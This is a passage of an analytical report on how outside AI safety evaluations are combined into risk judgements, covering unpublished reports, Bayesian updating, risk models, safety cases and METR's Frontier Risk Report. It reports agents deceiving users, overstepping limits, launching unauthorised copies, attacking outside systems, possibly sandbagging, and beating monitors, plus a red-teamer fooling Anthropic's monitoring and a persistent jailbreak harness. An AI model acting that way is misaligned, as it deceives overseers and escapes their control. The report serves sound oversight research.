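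METR's standard is that the public should have enough evidence to judge the findings, compare them with other sources and reach its own conclusions. METR acknowledged that the report did not meet this standard and that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. This matters especially because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Another competent team with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

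The road map argument is convincing for details of training methods, which a competitor could copy. It is weaker for results that show how quickly research is progressing but not how Anthropic achieved that progress. Outside readers can't tell how much of the redacted material belongs to each category. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to withhold evidence that could be published without increasing risk, so publishing the reason for each redaction would help.

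Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to the policy. If Anthropic reaches a different conclusion from Cotra's, outsiders will have to judge between them without most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

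One solution would be to show the full report to a second independent evaluator, which could publish its own estimate and say whether it agreed with METR's. This would test METR's judgement without giving competitors the details. Mowshowitz goes further and urges Congress to subpoena the full report, a proposal he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Readers who give no weight to the redacted evidence still have the AECI estimates, which suggest some acceleration but leave its size very uncertain.

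METR's October agreement with Anthropic should let METR publish more, because Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information. How much more will depend on how Anthropic interprets those categories. For example, evidence about training compute is not obviously information about model architecture, but Anthropic might consider some of it too revealing.

### Reports that never appear

Readers can still read the rest of a redacted report, but if a developer commissions a test and the results are never published, they may not know that the test took place.

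Suppose developers commission 100 reports, and 40 are adverse. Half of the adverse reports appear, compared with 90% of the favourable ones. The public then sees 20 adverse reports and 54 favourable ones, so only 27% of published reports are adverse, although the true share is 40%. Of the 26 missing reports, 20 are adverse. The probability that a missing report is adverse is therefore

P(adverse | unpublished) = (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.20 / 0.26 ≈ 77%

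The result depends on how much the two publication rates differ. If 80% of adverse reports appeared, the probability that a missing report was adverse would fall from 77% to 57%. If adverse and favourable reports were equally likely to appear, a missing report would have the same 40% chance of being adverse as any other, so readers could infer nothing from its absence. Nobody has published the real rates, so 77% is an illustration and not an estimate for any company.

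Readers can use this reasoning only if they know which tests a developer commissioned. Suppose a model has seven published reports, two of them adverse. A reader who knows only of those seven would put the adverse share at 29%. If a list showed that the developer had commissioned ten, the reader could apply the publication rates in the example and would expect about 2.3 of the three missing reports to be adverse. The adverse share would then be about 4.3 out of ten, or 43%.

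Current disclosures don't provide such a list. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI named several outside testers of o3 and said it reports their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". Readers of the system card can't tell which findings, if any, OpenAI left out on those grounds. METR lists its published work with developers on its website, but readers can't tell from this whether other reports stayed private.

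Announcing a review in advance partly protects it from being suppressed. Anthropic can block publication of SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report, but it has publicly announced the review, so readers would notice if it never appeared. Apollo has likewise announced two reports on OpenAI. Evaluators whose contracts are less well known may not have this protection.

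A useful list would name each evaluator, the hazard and model version it tested, the start date and the terms of publication. Developers would add each test when they commission it, before anyone knows the result, and later record whether the report appeared in full, in part or not at all. They would also explain any missing report, since the evaluator may have run out of time. If a test is too sensitive to name publicly, an independent body could keep the entry confidential and publish only the number of such tests. Even a complete list would not show tests that a developer decided against because it expected a bad result.

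## Methods for combining findings into a judgement of risk

Averaging the findings of several reports on a model can badly misrepresent its dangerous capabilities. Suppose six teams test whether a model can break into a hardened server, and only one gets a working attack. The average is one success in six, which looks like weak ability. But that one success shows that the model can break into the server, at least with that team's harness and budget, and the five failures show only that the ability is hard to draw out.

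Irregular and OpenAI also got different results when they tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's own experts saw the model defeat a hardened browser and operating system. Averaging the two results would have placed Astra somewhere in between, which neither result supports.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, cite the remark but argue that a long series of tests without a failure should still make people more confident. Null results on AI models also deserve some weight. The weight depends on how likely each test was to find the capability if the model had it.

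### Taking the strongest demonstration

The simplest alternative to averaging is to use the strongest of all the results on a capability. The reader checks that this result is genuine, then treats it as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The strongest demonstration must be checked because choosing the highest result also selects for mistakes. If 20 teams each have an independent 2% chance of reporting a false success, there is a 33% chance that at least one will do so. The Frontier Model Forum says replication usually concentrates on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, and the strongest demonstration will often be all three. Some demonstrations need less checking. For example, if a model writes an attack that opens a locked system, an expert can run the attack again.

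In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a version of this method as a common rule for developers. A model would trigger stronger safeguards if it could complete all 32 steps of UK AISI's company network test at a rate distinguishable from zero, using 100 million tokens and a fixed harness. They chose this threshold partly because no model released before 2026 had completed the test.

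To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. With the exact interval they use, however, a single completion always meets this requirement, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Fixing the number in advance, as they propose, prevents a developer from stopping early, but whoever chooses the number also decides how sensitive the rule is.

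The method's main weakness is that it gives no estimate of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, concludes that test data is most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely people are to use it or how bad the consequences would be.

### Multiplying the steps of a threat model

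To estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, an analyst can give each step of a threat model a probability and multiply them. For two steps, A and B, the formula is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

P(B | A) is the chance that B succeeds once A has succeeded. Evaluators who test each skill separately usually measure P(B) instead, and the two can be very different.

Take two steps with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. If they are independent, both succeed with probability 0.3. If the analyst doesn't know how they are related, the answer could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. It is 0.5 if B succeeds only in cases where A does. It can't fall below 0.1, because the two probabilities add up to 1.1 and so must overlap by at least 0.1. In general,

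max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The range of possible values for the probability that all the steps happen widens with more steps. For five steps with a probability of 0.8 each, this probability is 0.33 if the steps are independent. If we don't know whether they are independent, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

In real attacks, success at one step is often correlated with success at the next, because the same attacker attempts both. If half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time, the average success rate at each step is 50%. Multiplying the averages gives a 25% success rate for both steps, but the true rate is 41%, because the skilled attackers usually manage both.

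*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends dealing with this by adding the shared cause to the model. In the example, the analyst would calculate a result for each of the two groups separately and combine them at the end. Anterola and colleagues define each step's probability as conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying the probabilities is valid in principle. But they neglect correlation between stages when they fill in the numbers, and they use the same step probabilities for attackers of different skill.

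An attacker may also have a choice of routes. If a deceptive email works 30% of the time and a software flaw works 20% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in with probability

1 − (1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.2) = 0.44

if the two are independent. Any route that the analyst leaves out makes the total too low. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't claim to have included every path to success.

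Testing a whole attack avoids having to multiply the success rates for its separate parts. GPT-5.5's success rates on three separate skills in Irregular's tests multiply to 49%, but the model averaged only 26% on Irregular's longer scenarios. The longer scenarios used different tasks, however.

Anterola and colleagues put GPT-5.5's chance of success on UK AISI's company network at 20%, based on two completions in ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, so even a direct test of the whole attack needs many more attempts to give a precise estimate.

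### Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating is a way to give null results the right amount of weight. The reader needs three numbers: the probability that the model has the capability before seeing the report (the prior), the chance of a null result if the capability is present, and the chance of a null result if it is absent. The output is a revised probability, called the posterior:

P(present | null) = P(present) × P(null | present) / P(null)

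where

P(null) = P(present) × P(null | present) + P(absent) × P(null | absent)

Suppose the prior is 30%, and a good test misses the capability 20% of the time when it is present and correctly finds nothing 95% of the time when it is absent. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the capability, and the test misses 60 of them. The other 700 lack it, and 665 of those get a null result. So 60 of the 725 models with a null result have the capability, which makes the posterior about 8%.

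| Evidence | Probability that the model has the capability |
|---|---|
| No report yet | 30% |
| One null result | 8% |
| Two null results, fully independent | 2% |
| Two null results, fully dependent | 8% |
| One null result, if the model may recognise the test | 21% |

Two null results are fully dependent if the second team was bound to get the same result as the first. Most pairs are somewhere between fully dependent and fully independent.

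The last row assumes that evaluation awareness raises the chance of a miss from 20% to 60%. Apollo's results for GPT-5.5 are a reason to consider this possibility, although nobody knows the right figure. The posterior is then 21%, so the null result rules out much less.

More tests of the same kind would help little. The 60% miss rate could arise because half of all models with the capability recognise tests and always hide the capability, while the test misses 20% of the others. If a model that recognises one test also recognises the next, a second null result lowers the posterior only from 21% to 20%.

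The formula also shows why a demonstration can outweigh many null results. In the original example, a positive result has an 80% chance of occurring if the capability is present and a 5% chance if it is absent, so a positive result raises the probability that the capability is present from 30% to 87%. If experts then check the result and cut the chance of a false alarm to 0.1%, the probability rises to 99.7%. If they can rule out a false alarm, the probability is 100%, and no number of null results can lower it.

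The inputs to Bayesian updating are hard to choose. Evaluators rarely know how often their tests miss a capability, and reasonable people can start from different priors. After the same null result, a reader with a prior of 10% ends at about 2%, and a reader with a prior of 60% ends at 24%. Bayesian updating shows that these readers disagree about the prior and not about the test, but it doesn't settle their disagreement.

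### How one report changes the meaning of another

The methods so far combine evidence about a single claim, but reports on different claims can also affect one another. The clearest case is when one evaluator measures a capability with the filters off and another report describes a way to bypass those filters. The bypass can give people who want to misuse the capability access to it.

An evaluator might find that a model can complete a certain network attack in 30% of attempts with the filters off. If the filters stop 99% of attempts to misuse the released product, the overall chance of a successful attack is 0.3%. If another evaluator then finds a jailbreak that gets through 80% of the time, the chance rises to 24%, which is 80 times as high, although the capability report is unchanged. If the jailbreak also halves the model's success rate at the attack, the chance is 12%.

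GPT-5.5 is a real example of such a pair. Irregular measured its hacking skills, and UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for prohibited cyber requests. According to OpenAI, the institute's red team used Codex to build a custom harness that inserted the bypass into a conversation and kept it there across turns, so the attack worked on agents carrying out long tasks as well as on single questions. Until OpenAI closed the gap, readers had reason to treat Irregular's scores as a guide to what a skilled misuser could obtain. After a fix, the scores would serve as that guide again only if someone found another bypass.

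Other pairs of findings interact too:

| Finding by one evaluator | Finding by another | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores low on dangerous knowledge | It can underperform without its written reasoning revealing this | The low score is weaker evidence of inability |
| The model can exploit flaws in real software | It sometimes attacks systems outside its task | Harm no longer requires a malicious user |
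| The model gives expert advice on laboratory problems | Novices with its advice still fail in the laboratory | The advice adds less to the risk from novices |
| A jailbreak unlocks prohibited requests | The model is no better than a search engine at answering them | The jailbreak adds little risk |

Astra's reports fit the second row. Irregular found that the model could exploit previously unknown flaws, and UK AISI found that it sometimes attacked outside systems in a simulation without being asked. Either finding alone would be less worrying. METR groups such findings under means, motive and opportunity, which makes it easier to see when separate evaluators have together found evidence of all three.

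Two findings can be combined only if the reports describe compatible conditions. A jailbreak of the chat product may not work on the version for business customers, and a user limited to one million tokens cannot elicit an ability that appears only with 100 million. Before combining two findings, a reader should ask whether one person could have the access and budget that both require.

### Pooled expert judgement

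When the evidence is too thin or too mixed for a formula, an analyst can ask several experts for estimates and pool them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of experts to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants as a precedent.

Murray and colleagues use the IDEA procedure (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). The experts first read the evidence and privately give the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. They then discuss their reasons and estimate again, and the analyst combines the second set of answers. Asking for a range before pooling is meant to reduce overconfidence.

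The result depends partly on the rule for combining answers. If three experts put the chance of a serious attack at 1%, 2% and 30%, the ordinary average is 11% and the median is 2%. A third common rule, the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 4%. Averaging is more defensible here than for test results, because the experts are all answering the same question. But if the expert who answered 30% has seen a demonstration that the others haven't, the discussion gives that expert a chance to tell them about it, and their answers should then move towards 30%.

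Pooling experts' risk estimates can't correct a mistake that all the experts share. If they have all read the same system card and it overstates the strength of the safeguards, their estimates will all be too low, even if they agree closely. Agreement is more informative when some of the experts have seen the unpublished evidence.

The procedure is also slow. Murray and colleagues found that a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the hazard. By then the developer may have released another AI model. The researchers therefore tried having AI models play the part of experts.

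*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared such simulated experts with nine human specialists on one cyberattack scenario. The two groups gave similar probabilities that each step would succeed. They differed more on quantities, such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts often predicted much smaller effects and were more certain. The human experts also disagreed with each other most about quantities, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable. Expert judgement is therefore weakest for the most capable models, whose risks are also the hardest to estimate from tests alone.

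### Quantitative risk models

A quantitative risk model combines a threat model, test scores and expert estimates to produce an estimate of harm. For misuse, Murray and colleagues multiply four quantities:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Expected harm is calculated once without AI and once with it. In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success. The expected harm is $10 million a year. With an AI model's help, 150 groups make 20 attempts each and succeed 8% of the time. If the damage per success stays the same, the expected harm rises to $48 million a year, of which the AI model adds $38 million.

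Most of the increase in this example comes from the number of attempts, which triples from 1,000 to 3,000, while the success rate rises by a factor of only 1.6. A capability evaluation that measured success rates would have missed the increase in attempts.

The method has six steps:

1. Choose a small set of scenarios that represent the hazard, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate.
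3. Estimate the harm without AI from past incidents and other records.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, usually benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change with an AI model at a given level on the benchmark.
6. Draw thousands of random values from the experts' ranges, calculate the harm for each draw, and report the spread.

The fifth step links test scores to risk. The analyst might tell an expert the hardest hacking task that a hypothetical AI model can reliably solve, then ask for the chance that a criminal group using that model could write a certain kind of malware. After collecting estimates for about five levels of difficulty, the analyst can draw a curve through them and read off an estimate for any model with a known score. This assumes that a model able to solve a hard task can also solve the easier ones, which is often untrue of real models.

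The curve can also go out of date quickly. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues used two public hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as saturated, because models were scoring about 93% on it.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated that the best AI systems of the time raised expected harm in seven of the nine. None of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and published them so that other experts could dispute specific numbers.

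Anterola and colleagues estimated how far a developer would have to restrict access to keep the added harm below a limit. They multiply the estimated harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through an API, lower for access limited to vetted customers, and potentially above 1 for a model whose weights anyone can download. They start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion a year in harm worldwide. On their assumptions, a developer could keep the added harm below $1 billion a year only by cutting effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level, which implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year.

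The 1.5% is very uncertain. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which alone would put the figure anywhere from 0.75% to 7.5%. Anterola and colleagues also chose illustrative values for the attack volumes, success rates and exposure factors. The $1 billion limit comes from a California law that counts the damage from a single incident, whereas their estimate adds up many attacks over a year. The conclusion that public access exceeds the limit is sturdier, because it holds even at the $100 billion end of the interval. Whether vetted access would stay below the limit depends on data that outsiders don't have, such as how often the vetting wrongly accepts a criminal.

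For biological weapons, the same researchers decided that there was too little evidence to set a numerical limit. Attacks have been so rare that past incidents are little help in estimating how likely one is, and most of the numbers would have to come from expert estimates.

Dependence between quantities is also a problem for these models. If an AI model makes attacks more likely to succeed, more people will probably attempt them, but Murray and colleagues don't include this link. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with 5 quantities has 10 pairs that might be related, and a model with 10 quantities has 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, an assumption Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified".

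Murray and colleagues also expect their method to understate the total when a few extreme events cause most of the harm, because the experts estimate average values. They recommend modelling such events separately.

Assessors can instead build the dependencies in from the start with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each quantity to those that influence it. Murray and colleagues use a simple one to add up their estimates. Jackson and colleagues describe a more ambitious version that includes defences and calculates the chance that a threat crosses a set limit. A developer could agree in advance to pause a release at that point. These networks need a great many estimates. For a yes-or-no outcome, 10 yes-or-no influences have 1,024 possible combinations, each of which may need its own probability. A standard network also can't represent a loop, such as defenders improving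 in response to attacks and attackers then changing their methods in response.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that there is still no principled way to select and combine test results, incident records and expert estimates. Until there is one, a risk model is more useful for finding which uncertainty matters most than for producing a single risk estimate. If that estimate barely changes when the success rate doubles but changes tenfold depending on the number of attackers, another capability test is probably not the best use of money.

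### Safety cases with more than one line of argument

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "releasing this model to the public will not materially help anyone build a biological weapon", and divides it into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. The result is a degree of confidence in the top claim, along with the assumptions behind it.

Confidence in a safety case tends to fall as the case depends on more claims. If it depends on 20 independent claims and reviewers are 95% confident in each, they should be 36% confident that all 20 are true. To be 95% confident in the whole case, they would need about 99.7% confidence in each claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports this problem in a safety case for cyber misuse, where the calculated confidence could fall towards zero. One remedy is to make a weaker claim with better support, for example,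 that harmful failures occur in fewer than one in 1,000 uses rather than never.

The calculation is only as reliable as its assumption that the claims are independent. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby propose different calculations for claims with different degrees of dependence. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they would also check the logic, search for objections that could defeat the argument, and examine the remaining risks, rather than rely on a number alone.

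A second, separate argument for the same claim can protect a safety case against a mistaken assumption. *Safety Cases* (2024) rated a range of arguments for the safety of advanced AI on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three, which gives AI developers good reason to use more than one.

A safety claim about biological misuse might rest on two lines of argument. The first is that the model lacks the necessary ability. This argument relies on capability evaluations and assumes that the testers drew out the model's full ability. The second is that the safeguards would prevent misuse even if the model had the ability. This argument relies on safeguard tests and assumes that the red team was as strong as a real attacker.

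Bloomfield and Littlewood worked out how much a second line can add. Let α be the doubt that remains about the claim when the evidence is favourable and the line's assumptions are true. Let p be the chance that one line's assumptions are false, and r the chance that both lines' assumptions are false. If readers cautiously treat the claim as false when it has no sound line of argument, the greatest doubt they should have is

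one line: α(1 − p) + p

two lines: α(1 − r) + r

The second formula gives no extra credit when both lines are sound. With α and p both at 10%, the results are:

| Lines of argument | Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Minimum confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One | Does not apply | 81% |
| Two | 10% | 81% |
| Two | 5% | 85.5% |
| Two | 1% | 89.1% |
| Two | 0% | 90% |

If the assumptions always fail together, the second line of argument adds nothing. The two biological arguments could fail together if both teams had the same short deadline or the same weak checkpoint.

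More evidence for a single line has limited value too. Unlimited capability testing could reduce α to zero, but p would still be 10%, so the guaranteed confidence could not exceed 90%. To exceed that, the developer would need either better reasons to believe the assumption or another line that doesn't depend on it.

Bloomfield and Littlewood also considered combining a statistical test with a mathematical proof that a program has no faults of a certain kind. If the two sets of assumptions are independent and each has a 10% chance of being false, confidence rises to 98.1%. Although nobody can offer a comparable proof about a frontier model's behaviour, the example is relevant because a single failure in the test refutes the proof. In the same way, one genuine demonstration of a dangerous ability refutes the argument that the model lacks it, and the safety case then has to rely on the safeguards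 alone.

Favourable evidence can occasionally reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found that adding a second line of evidence cut doubt to a third of its earlier level in one plausible example. In other examples, a second line that fully supported the claim left less confidence than the first line alone. They took no position on whether confidence falls in this way when experts judge real systems.

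A perfect score on a deception test can be less reassuring than a score with a few ordinary errors, and can even reduce confidence that a model is honest. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that a model is honest, and a new test then finds no deception in thousands of runs. If an honest model would get a perfect score only half the time, because of innocent mistakes, and a dishonest model that recognises tests would get one 90% of the time, the reader's confidence should fall to 83%.

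Safety cases and risk models can support each other. Jackson and colleagues suggest using a risk model's estimates as evidence in a safety case, which then explains why the estimates justify a decision. A reviewer can challenge either the estimates or the reasoning without redoing both.

### Aggregation risk

Even if every report is individually sound, small doubts can add up. Suppose seven evaluators each examine a different hazard, and each is 95% confident that the model poses no serious danger of that kind. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 30% chance that at least one of them is wrong. If the relationship between their mistakes is unknown, the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 35%. A reader who concluded from seven favourable reports that the model was 95% likely to be safe would be making an error recognised in financial auditing.

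The auditor of a large group of companies often relies on other auditors to check the subsidiaries. ISA 600, the international standard for such audits, defines aggregation risk as the probability that undetected and uncorrected errors add up to more than is tolerable in the group's accounts. For example, if a group can tolerate $10 million of errors and the auditor of each of its five subsidiaries could overlook $3 million, the total could reach $15 million even though every subsidiary passed. The standard therefore requires the group auditor to set a stricter limit for each subsidiary than for the group.

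The same principle would help with AI. A developer that wants at most a 5% chance of missing any serious danger across seven hazards can't accept a 5% chance for each. If it doesn't know how the evaluators' mistakes are related, it would have to limit the chance of a miss to about 0.7% for each hazard. Few of today's null results are strong enough to show that a limit this low has been met.

The comparison with accounting fails in several ways. A group auditor has a list of the subsidiaries and can direct and review the other auditors' work, but no complete list of an AI model's hazards exists, and an evaluator that tests for one hazard usually has no authority over those testing for others. Accounting errors are also all measured in money, so they can be added together, and an overstatement in one subsidiary may offset an understatement in another. There is no agreed unit for adding the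 chance of a cyberattack to the chance that a model is deceptive.

The risks from separate findings can also multiply instead of adding. One evaluator might accept a model's hacking ability because the filters seem strong, while another accepts weak filters because the model's hacking ability seems modest. Each judgement looks reasonable alone but relies on an assumption that the other evaluator has found to be false. Stricter limits for each evaluator might not reveal the problem. Someone has to read both reports to notice that the evaluators can't both be right to call the risk acceptable.

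## Who combines the reports, and what they have concluded

Usually, only the developer's staff read every outside report on a new model. They choose which findings to summarise in the system card, rate the model against the company's own thresholds and decide whether to release it.

OpenAI combined the reports for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's ratings, which did not require agreement from anyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It also rated Astra High for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level.

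The developer has the most information, since it can see unpublished test results and records of how staff and customers use the model. It may also publish bad news. OpenAI disclosed that the 6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak, which led it to change what they refuse. It also disclosed that Astra 6.2 was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests. But the developer has a commercial interest in releasing the model, and readers of the card can't check what it left out.

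Even a frank card may leave readers to connect the findings themselves. Astra 6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor on high-level biology tests and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz considered these findings together and worried that the model might be sandbagging on biology, which the biology scores alone would have given no reason to suspect. He still doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology.

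Commentators like Mowshowitz can combine what a developer publishes, but they have to trust the developer about what it doesn't publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's August 2026 report on its own risks moderately good news, assuming the company was not silently omitting the worst. An outsider needs non-public evidence to test that assumption. METR had such evidence from four developers when it wrote its Frontier Risk Report.

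### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The Frontier Risk Report assesses the danger of a "rogue deployment" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. In a rogue deployment, a set of AI agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR published its findings in May.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote a single public report about all four. It did not need the companies' approval for the public report, and described this as a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements.

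METR built its assessment on six key facts, which it organised under means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the main evidence and findings under each heading:

| Question | Main evidence | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what harmful actions could agents take? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and companies' accounts of how they use agents | Agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to verify. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary. |
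| Motive: might agents attempt harmful actions? | Real incidents, cheating in METR's tests, training incentives and companies' red-teaming | Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to complete hard tasks, or to appear to. METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. |
| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed despite the safeguards? | Information on model architecture and monitoring, and a red-team exercise inside Anthropic | Agents relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it was likely to work. Real monitors caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and an attacker could disable or fool them. |

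METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

A rogue deployment requires means, motive and opportunity. METR therefore needed evidence of all three to show that a small one was plausible, but it could rule out a highly robust one by showing that any one of them was missing. It chose means, so ruling out a highly robust deployment depends heavily on the finding that agents were poor at strategy and stealth. That finding is a null result about capability, which better elicitation could have overturned. It is also likely to go out of date quickly, since METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

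The evidence on motive makes a small unauthorised deployment more plausible than a large one. An agent that has run out of computing time might start unauthorised copies of itself just to finish its task. Keeping those copies running while the company searches for them would probably require a longer-term goal, and METR had not seen agents pursue one outside artificial scenarios.

METR relied mainly on actual incidents, which it took from system cards, companies' private reports and its own tests. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment. It rated each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended) and deceptiveness (what the agent did to avoid detection). An agent that broke out of its test environment and then told the user would score high on overreach and low on deceptiveness.

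This choice avoids some of the problem of evaluation awareness, because many of the incidents happened during real work. But METR's collection contains only incidents that somebody noticed, so it would not include an agent that sought power and fooled the monitors. The lack of known power-seeking is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring would have caught it.

### Fooling the monitors at Anthropic

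The red-team exercise is the best example of how METR combined its evidence. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems, acting as a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort.

This result alone understates how much protection the monitors offered against models, because the researcher could plan in private. Models at the time had to do their difficult planning in written reasoning, which a monitor can read. METR found that monitors would have caught the plot almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes, and concluded that those models would find it very hard to do what the researcher had done.

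That conclusion depends on two further claims. The first is that the models could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR supported this with architectural information from the companies and with four benchmarks on which models had to answer without written reasoning. The second is that the written reasoning accurately reflected what the model was doing. METR ran experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be, but it also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

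Later tests have weakened this part of the argument. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on maths problems without written reasoning was about half an hour, far longer than its predecessor's. A model that can plan an attack on a monitor without writing the plan down would be in much the same position as METR's researcher. Half an hour of maths is still far short of weeks of sabotage, but METR's conclusion about February and March may not hold for the models of late 2026. METR tentatively planned a second assessment for that period.

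The Frontier Risk Report is the broadest independent synthesis so far, but it covers only part of a risk profile. It does not estimate how much the four companies' models would help a criminal hacker or someone trying to make a biological weapon. METR assessed companies rather than individual models. It considers periodic company assessments much more promising for misalignment than testing each model at release, because a rogue deployment could begin before a model reaches any customer.

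### What the four companies could keep out

METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the disclosure of its non-public information. Since METR wrote the private reports before asking for that approval, a company could have read an unfavourable report on itself and withdrawn. The public can't tell whether a fifth company did so.

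The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It said the companies had redacted nothing else important to those conclusions, but that they had removed a number of interesting supporting details, which it did not flag.

METR chose to leave some things out. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. METR said its need for good working relationships with companies had influenced both the option to withdraw silently and how hard it contested redactions. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments.

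Because of these choices, readers can't tell which company had the weakest monitoring, though they do get a clear answer, which METR stands by, on whether rogue deployments were plausible in the industry. If three companies had excellent monitors and the fourth had poor ones, METR could accurately write that quality varied, and a customer of the fourth would not learn that its supplier was the one with poor monitors.

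### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic combines evidence about its own models in documents it calls Risk Reports, and METR has reviewed several of them or their forerunners. The earliest review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covers Anthropic's argument that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work in ways that led to catastrophe. METR saw both the full and redacted texts. METR (2026) published a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, covering two successive versions of Anthropic's argument.

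These reviews are useful because the developer and reviewer start from much the same evidence, so any disagreement is more likely to come from their reasoning than from different test conditions.

| METR's review | Anthropic's position | What METR could see | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | Catastrophic risk was very low | The report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support this, but other evidence did |
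| October 2026, misalignment | Risk was low | Anthropic's internal report only | It questioned the method but agreed that risk was low |
| November 2026, automated research | Risk was low and the models had not reached the warning threshold | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the threshold |

METR's May review covered Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research in any field. Besides the weak survey and the gap in the argument about gradual acceleration, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone.

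METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway, because more evidence had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. The lack of such reports is informative only after many people have used a model, so it could not have supported the decision to release it. A careful reader could not have told from Anthropic's written case at the time that the conclusion was right.

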